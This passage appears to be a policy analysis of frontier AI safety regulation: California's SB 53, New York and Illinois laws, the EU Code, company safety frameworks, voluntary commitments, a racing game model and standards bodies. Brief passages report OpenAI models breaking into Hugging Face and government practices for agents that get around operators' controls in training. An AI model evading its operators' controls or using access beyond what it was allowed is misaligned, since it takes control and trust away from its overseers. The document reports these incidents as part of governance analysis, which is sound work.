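An early draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. According to a California Assembly analysis, the requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. Illinois has now adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

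According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois bill regulates auditors' access, reports, record-keeping and the publication of results. An auditor could check whether the yearly review happened, whether the company followed its framework, and whether it ignored one of its own triggers, none of which outsiders can see from a published policy. But because the audit concerns compliance, a company with a useless threshold could still pass.

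California legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before SB 53 passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The same company could face an EU fine of up to $600 million under Article 101 of the AI Act. California's fine alone gives a large developer little reason to delay a profitable release, though fines for several violations could total more than $1 million and a public lawsuit might drive away customers or investors.

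The fines apply if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden false statement, or breaks its own framework. In California, only the Attorney General can sue. Illinois has the same restriction, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue.

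Besides fines, New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity and not its models, so this requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for failing to file is small, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. More important for review schedules, the new office can make rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or to report more after an incident. It could close some gaps without new legislation.

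### What the compliance frameworks add

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's legal framework in California and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

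These documents cover some risks that the companies' own policies have dropped. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's compliance framework does. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework. Its compliance framework includes "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no definite tiers for this risk. OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

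OpenAI's compliance framework also has a better procedure for changes than the Preparedness Framework. The company's lawyers oversee updates, and material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is responsible for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with its justifications within 30 days, apparently because the law requires the company to document and explain revisions. The Preparedness Framework contains no such promise.

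One objection to keeping two documents is that a company can put its strongest promises in the one nobody can enforce, and OpenAI's documents partly support this. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. In the compliance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but says only that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable. It also says it "may" seek outside expert advice, without committing to do so.

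A modest promise can be worth more if someone can enforce it. Until 2026, a developer that broke its safety policy in California risked mainly embarrassment. Now it risks a lawsuit if the promise it breaks is in its legal framework. SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, even outside its legal framework. If a company publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it, the Attorney General might have a case. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

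That reply answers only part of the objection, because the ban on false statements doesn't stop a company from deleting a voluntary promise and truthfully announcing that it has done so. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". But fifty-four days after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped the pledge to pause from its voluntary policy, and SB 53 did not prevent this.

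A company could narrow the difference between its compliance framework and its voluntary policy by stating in the framework that it will follow the policy. Each material change to either document would then need a published justification, and breaking the voluntary policy could lead to a fine. The company would have to write its voluntary promises more carefully, and might make fewer of them. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for the duties that matter most, such as when to halt development.

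### "Trust but verify" and enforcement so far

SB 53 is based on the idea that legislators don't yet know which safety rules work. Acting too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way out of this dilemma. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

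The Carnegie Endowment published the report on 10 November 2026 to guide the people carrying out the law. One of the report's authors has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic.

So far, this arrangement relies more on trust than on verification. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services test a model or order a change to a framework. Officials depend largely on what companies send them, so employees who know the facts are especially important. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But this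 protection excludes many engineers who might notice a problem, and legislators removed contractors from it before the bill passed.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. One early decision they identify is how detailed a framework must be. This affects enforcement, because an official can check a promise to "test every model for biological risk before release" but can do little with a promise to "take appropriate steps". New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", which gives its regulator a somewhat better basis for enforcement.

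Any record of enforcement is short because, as of November 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and only California and the EU could act under these rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained in 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53. A complaint can draw attention to a possible breach but doesn't establish one, and SB 53 itself doesn't let the group sue. The Attorney General would have to sue and show, for example, that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework or had made a misleading statement about it.

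Much of what happens before a lawsuit is confidential. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and protected employees' reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on employees' reports, but both will contain only anonymised totals. Readers may learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies had them or whether those companies revised their policies afterwards.

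In Europe, the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began a year after the duties themselves, on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the possible measures. A request for information may never become public, but it could still lead a company to change its framework. The AI Office receives the full text of the framework and can compare it with the company's reports on its models, whereas California's officials start from the published version, from which the company may have omitted material.

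## Whether voluntary commitments can replace regulation

Even where the law requires a safety policy, the developer writes most of its content, and many of the largest companies' promises about severe risks have no law behind them at all. Donald Trump favours leaving much of the job to the companies. In September 2026 he told reporters that they "have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. To replace regulation, companies' promises would have to pass five tests:

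1. They cover every developer whose models could cause severe harm.
2. They are specific enough for an outsider to tell when a company has broken one.
3. Companies keep them.
4. They hold up when a competitor could profit by ignoring them.
5. Breaking one costs the company something.

Voluntary commitments have so far failed to cover enough developers or attach adequate consequences to a breach, and their record on the other tests is mixed at best. Laws can fail these tests too. SB 53, for instance, doesn't require a safety policy from a start-up with revenue below $500 million, however dangerous its model. The evidence against voluntary commitments therefore supports regulation in general without justifying any particular law.

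### Developers without a policy

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025, when their safety policies were due. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve that had published one and name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They list IBM and Samsung in neither group. At least three in ten signatories therefore failed to keep a promise to publish a document, which is about the easiest promise a company can make.

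Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers and urges four of them to publish a full safety framework: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The three Chinese companies must follow Chinese law, but without a published policy, outsiders can't see what they would do if a model became dangerous.

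These gaps matter because if nine developers block help with biological weapons and a tenth doesn't, an attacker can use the tenth developer's model. Similarly, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said in November 2026 that voluntary commitments were not enough, because one company's failure could put the public at risk even if most others followed safety standards.

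A law can bind a company that refuses to make voluntary commitments, but usually only if the company does business where the law applies. A state law can do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights online.

### What twelve policies commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, graded twelve safety policies to find out what each one committed its company to do.

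The 65 criteria are adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and are divided into four equally weighted groups. Each policy receives a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Companies score higher for writing that they "will" do something than for writing that they "may consider" it. One researcher gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency.

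The median policy scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
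| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, probably because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that AI companies could copy. Setting limits on risk is harder, and even together the best practices score only 39%. A regulator could therefore require better governance now, but would struggle to write precise risk limits that no developer has yet worked out.

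Some policies have become less specific. In a February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. xAI also removed the draft's capability thresholds, a month after releasing Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them. Google DeepMind replaced part of one threshold's definition, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though there may have been good reasons for them.

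The researchers graded companies' written policies against a deliberately demanding benchmark, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company has dealt with 18% of the risk. Companies' practices may be better or worse than their policies. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

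The 54% figure may also make improvement look easier than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models risks little by promising a lot. Still, an outsider who wants to prove a breach has to start from the policy's wording, and most of these policies contain little that would help.

### Whether companies kept their promises

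In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so even the signatories presented them as a stopgap.

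In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

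On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 (83%), while Apple met four (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and some companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either.

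It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may show only that a company had promised to do what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after making a promise, what they did and whether they would have done it without the promise.

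For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies that were also in the December 2025 edition, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one.

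These grades are informed opinions. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, their individual grades are confidential, and the Future of Life Institute says it can't verify the companies' claims. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military work, may explain part of the fall since December. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, so a company can lose marks without having broken any promise.

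The index is more useful for its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Readers can check this against the companies' own policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

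The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the experts, went further, writing in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the index that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates the change at Anthropic, which still promises to keep its existing safeguards against weapons whatever its rivals do. But it did drop its pledge to pause, giving competition as the main reason.

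### Why careful companies may still rush

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model almost ready. Each can wait until it has finished its safeguards or rush the release. The table shows invented profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A rushes** | 12, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B waits, A earns $12 billion by rushing and $10 billion by waiting. If B rushes, A earns $6 billion by rushing and $2 billion by waiting. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B. So both rush and earn $6 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each by both waiting. The public also bears a higher risk of disaster, which isn't in the table because neither company pays for it.

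A promise to wait doesn't change these numbers, even if it holds only as long as the other company waits, because A can still gain $2 billion by rushing once B is waiting. A conditional promise works only if A can see what B is doing and respond in time. This helps explain companies' cautious statements in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company committed to slowing or pausing first.

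The game is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers release models repeatedly. Suppose each company would respond to a single rush by rushing in every later round. Rushing then gains A $2 billion once but costs it $4 billion in each later round. A does better to wait if it values a dollar in the next round at more than a third of a dollar today. But the threat of retaliation works only if the companies can detect each other's breaches, and it fails if one of them believes that the next model will settle the race.

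Good conduct may also be profitable. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that after a few did so, those companies became much more interested in the practices. In the example, if waiting brought A staff and customers worth more than $2 billion, A would wait whenever B did. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he acknowledges that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". This probably works better for cheap, visible practices than for holding back a profitable model.

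### What penalty would change the outcome

How strongly a fine deters a company depends on the expected fine, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected fine for rushing is more than $2 billion, A no longer gains by rushing when B waits. If it is more than $4 billion, A does better by waiting, whatever B does.

If the penalty for rushing is between $2 billion and $4 billion, A will wait if it trusts B to wait, and rush if it doesn't. Voluntary promises become useful in this range because a company no longer has a reason to break its promise if its rival keeps its own. A moderate penalty could therefore make promises more reliable, even if it were too small to work without them.

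| Chance that a company that rushes has to pay | Fine above which both can safely agree to wait | Fine above which waiting is always better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 5% | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed to deter a violation. Audits and whistleblower protections can therefore deter violations as much as larger penalties can, and without them the necessary fine could be more than a company could pay.

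SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to matter in this example. It would take 2,000 violations, each fined the full amount, to reach $2 billion. The maximum is 0.005% of a company's revenue if it makes $20 billion a year, and about 0.2% for the smallest company that has to write a framework. Even the EU's maximum fine, which would be $600 million for the larger company, is too small.

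Whether a fine deters a company from rushing depends on how much the company would gain by it. If rushing were worth $100 million instead of $2 billion, a $600 million fine would be enough as long as the company had more than a one-in-six chance of paying it. California would still need to find and punish more than 100 violations to deter the company.

Officials can also take away the profit from rushing. Suppose a regulator could force a rushed model off the market, leaving A with $2 billion instead of $12 billion. If B waits, a 20% chance of this would reduce A's expected profit from rushing to $10 billion (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2), the same as it would earn by waiting. The power to stop or recall a release can therefore deter a company that would treat a fine as a business cost.

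A voluntary commitment has no penalty of its own. A company that breaks one may lose customers, employees or the trust of officials, but only if someone notices. It can also avoid much of the embarrassment by revising the commitment before breaking it and explaining why.

### The case for voluntary policies

Companies can act before legislators agree on what to require. Anthropic's first safety policy took effect more than two years before SB 53. Governments can also act quickly, although writing good general rules takes them time. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute.

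Developers also know things that legislators don't, such as which tests are still informative and which safeguards annoy legitimate users, and they see new abilities months before the public does. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal. These are good reasons to let developers propose methods, but they don't make developers neutral judges of their own results.

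Voluntary policies have been most valuable as trials for regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks before any law required them, and now California requires large developers to have one. When one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to argue that it is impossible. If the practice works badly, legislators can avoid copying it.

Some companies have also taken costly steps that no law required. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November 2026, to delay the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic said it wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur reports that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

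Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. By contrast, OpenAI paused some of its training in August after its models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei also said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. In a reply that thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. He also cited the company's biological safeguards, which are strict enough that some competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

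Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, who had listed counterexamples. They included Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, its deals for $500 billion in computing power, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei said some of these were ordinary business and others could have been handled better. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

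These sacrifices are evidence that a company can put safety ahead of profit. But Anthropic chose their timing and size, and it can stop making them at any time. Amodei has proposed that the law should keep a significantly more capable new model out of capabilities research for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants for everyone. The difference gives a fair idea of how much further a company may be willing to go when its rivals have to follow the same rule.

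### The dispute since 2023

The people who developed safety policies didn't expect them to replace regulation. ARC Evals, which later became METR, set out the idea of responsible scaling policies in September 2023 and described them as a testbed for methods that regulators could use later. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, wrote the following month that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He expected some developers not to adopt them and oversight to be inadequate. He supported them because he thought they made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely.

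Some critics called the policies a distraction from the binding limits, or the halt to development, that they wanted governments to impose. Siméon Campos, later one of Stelling's co-authors, argued in October 2023 that such policies fell short of established risk management and gave policymakers a misleading picture of the risks.

Events since then support parts of both positions. Christiano was right about incomplete adoption and weak oversight, and the laws in California and New York do build on the companies' frameworks. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But the laws have the same main weakness as the frameworks, which is that developers choose their own thresholds. Nobody can know whether stricter laws would have come sooner if companies had made no voluntary commitments.

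A related fear is that large developers will shape the law to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic by requiring its rivals to adopt practices it already has. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think the industry should design its own regulation. He also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who has said the agency could do much more with its existing powers.

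Compliance costs can protect established companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose meeting a safety law costs $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 5% for a start-up that brings in $100 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did, but then a small company with a dangerous model escapes the rules. A better compromise would be to base the main safety duties on what a model can do and have the government pay for some of the testing that smaller developers need.

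Karpf's objection also applies to voluntary oversight. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires them. He expects evaluators without legal backing to be outmatched by the company's own staff or to end up applying for jobs there. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report, which partly answers this concern, but it also left out evidence at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

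### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Each company promised four layers of control:

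- internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers most of the leading American developers and no other companies. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed it, and the other four are the ones the institute urged to publish a full safety framework. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety policies, did not sign either.

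Only some of the accord's commitments are specific enough that a breach would be obvious. A company without an outside auditor or a board committee clearly hasn't done what it promised, but it would be hard to prove that its controls weren't "robust", the word used in the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The quoted passages contain no capability thresholds, deadlines or duty to publish an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to develop standards together later.

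After two months, it is too early to say whether the companies are keeping their promises. *AI #197* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of them. Both companies had pledged this before the accord, so the accord may deserve little of the credit. Outsiders will struggle to check whether the companies keep their other promises if the audits stay private. The White House has already decided not to publish its separate, voluntary framework for testing models before release, and only a select group of companies can see it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

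Competition may give companies little reason to break the accord. The main American rivals accepted the same duties on the same day, so none had to go first, and an auditor costs far less than a delayed release. But no company promised to hold back a model that fails an audit, so both companies in the two-developer game could honour the accord in full and still rush.

Breaking the accord carries no penalty. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might be sued under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but one that openly abandoned the accord would probably face only criticism. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

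## Who writes the standards and how fast they can be updated

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors and to develop standards together later. Until those standards exist, an auditor mostly has to judge each company against its own policy. Common standards would let auditors compare developers and give lawmakers something more precise to require than "robust" controls.

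### What a standard could settle

Developers and governments don't agree on how bad an event has to be to count as a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical definition. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be well past SB 53's threshold of 50 dead or seriously injured but might not count as catastrophic under the UK's definition.

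Companies also use the same words for different things. OpenAI uses "High" to describe what a model can do, while Meta, according to the Forum, uses it to describe the risk of releasing a model in a particular way, such as to a limited group or with downloadable weights.

Standards could also specify how to test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that have to follow the EU Code and SB 53. Under its sample threshold for cyberattacks, a model is dangerous if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The threshold doesn't specify how many challenges the developer must use or whether the human experts may use AI tools. If they may, they will work faster as the tools improve, and a challenge that once took eight hours will no longer count.

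Using more challenges makes the test more reliable. Suppose a model can solve 60% of such challenges, which puts it past the threshold. If the developer tests it on 20 independent challenges of equal difficulty, it will score below 50% about 13% of the time. With 100 challenges, this happens less than 2% of the time.

A standard could then specify what evidence is enough to call a model safe. It might require the developer to treat a model as past the threshold unless the test rules this out with 95% confidence. To be cleared, the model could solve at most 5 challenges in a test of 20, or 41 in a test of 100. A small test makes it harder to clear a model, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

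Incident reports also need standard contents. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, requires the state's reporting system to cover four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The list omits the cause and the safeguard that failed, which other developers would most need to know. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, distinguished formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A standard format could serve both, with sensitive details going only to officials.

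### The bodies writing standards and guidance

In the United States, NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, are responsible for most of this work. The centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its job includes developing guidance and working with industry on voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

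The NIST document closest to a developer's safety policy, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is a draft. It is the second version of voluntary guidelines on identifying, measuring and reducing the risk that people misuse general-purpose models. NIST revised the first version after comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on evaluating models. Comments on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version since. Anthropic put seven versions of its safety policy into effect between that date and July 2026.

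NIST has issued guidance on incidents faster. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for responding to AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. OpenAI had faced this kind of incident at Hugging Face three months earlier. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

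The White House had asked for such work in July 2025, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem at the May workshop. The agencies also built on NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. Adapting an accepted method is much quicker than inventing one, which may be why the guidelines on dangerous capabilities have taken longer.

CAISI has few resources for a larger programme. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. NIST also draws on a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had published no records of the group's meetings or achievements, so outsiders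 can't easily tell who influences the guidance.

ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and check its own performance. It contains no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could be certified without deciding when a model gives too much help with biological weapons.

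CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked them to cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, and not the severe risks of frontier models. For those risks, the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard is available. The Code could remain in use for years if nobody writes that standard.

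The Frontier Model Forum has the most direct access to current practice because its members build the models. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when it surveyed their safety policies. It is working on standard ways to assess capabilities, but its reports are not binding. An association of developers is also poorly placed to decide how much risk the public should accept, and the Forum itself writes that this decision requires wide public discussion.

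### Drafting times and company revisions

The table gives drafting times for new documents, followed by the gaps between revisions of two established ones.

| Document | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practices for AI incidents | Workshop in May 2026 | Published in October 2026 | 5 months |
| EU Code of Practice | First meeting in September 2024 | Published in July 2025 | 9 months |
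| NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity | Concept paper in February 2025 | Preliminary draft in December 2025 | 10 months to a draft |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Request in May 2023 | Due in April 2025 | Missed a 23-month deadline |
| ISO/IEC 27001 on information security | 2013 edition | 2022 edition | 9 years |
| NIST incident response guide | Second revision in 2012 | Third revision in 2025 | 13 years |

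The dates for the NIST profile come from *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025), and those for the incident guide come from *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026).

Anthropic's median gap between policy versions is about six weeks, shorter than any of these timelines, but most of its revisions were amendments. Anthropic and OpenAI each went 13 to 16 months between full rewrites, while the EU produced a whole Code in nine months. The companies may not have been drafting anything for long periods between rewrites, so this doesn't show that the EU writes faster. It does suggest that standards bodies can produce a new document about as often as companies replace theirs.

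Standards bodies are slow to make small corrections. Anthropic fixed its ambiguous definition of faster AI progress in 37 days. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and NIST planned a formal review of its general AI Risk Management Framework by 2028, five years after publishing it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double 15 times in five years. A standards body for frontier AI would need a quick way to correct a definition or replace an outdated test without reopening the rest of the document.

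A small organisation can update its work quickly. METR updated its template in August 2025 for the final EU Code, and again 97 days later to include SB 53. But METR doesn't have to get competing companies or governments to agree, and much of a standard's usefulness comes from that agreement.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A legislature can pass a law that requires companies to follow a named standard. If the law names a particular edition, the requirement stays the same when experts replace that edition. For example, a law that required the 2013 version of ISO/IEC 27001 would still require it today. If the law refers to the latest edition, the requirement updates automatically, but a private committee can then change companies' legal duties without a vote by elected representatives.

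The EU instead uses a presumption of compliance. Once the Commission has officially listed a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. A company can choose another method, but must then show that the method is adequate. This leaves room for better techniques, although most companies will probably follow the standard because it is legally safer.

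SB 53 has a weaker rule, which requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into its framework. Some summaries make this sound stronger. The Governor of California (2025) described it as a duty to explain how the company "has incorporated" them, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to documenting the developer's alignment with standards. Under the statute's wording, a company could arguably comply by explaining that it had considered NIST's draft guidelines and adopted none of them. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

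The duty still has some effect because California can seek a fine from a company that breaks a promise in its framework to follow a standard. A cautious company may therefore say only that a standard "informs" its work.

California gives federal standards a firmer role in incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal document instead of California's reporting rules. A developer that makes this choice but doesn't meet the federal requirements violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer qualifies, so a federal agency couldn't weaken California's reporting rules by weakening its own guidance.

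Even voluntary guidance could become binding this way. The October incident practices cover notifying the government, but they would qualify only if their reporting terms matched California's closely enough, including its 15-day deadline.

Guidance can also matter in court without any designation. In Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, lawyers suggest that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use NIST's cybersecurity profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. A company that ignored the profile might then have to explain why, even though NIST had called it voluntary.

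### One requirement written in three ways

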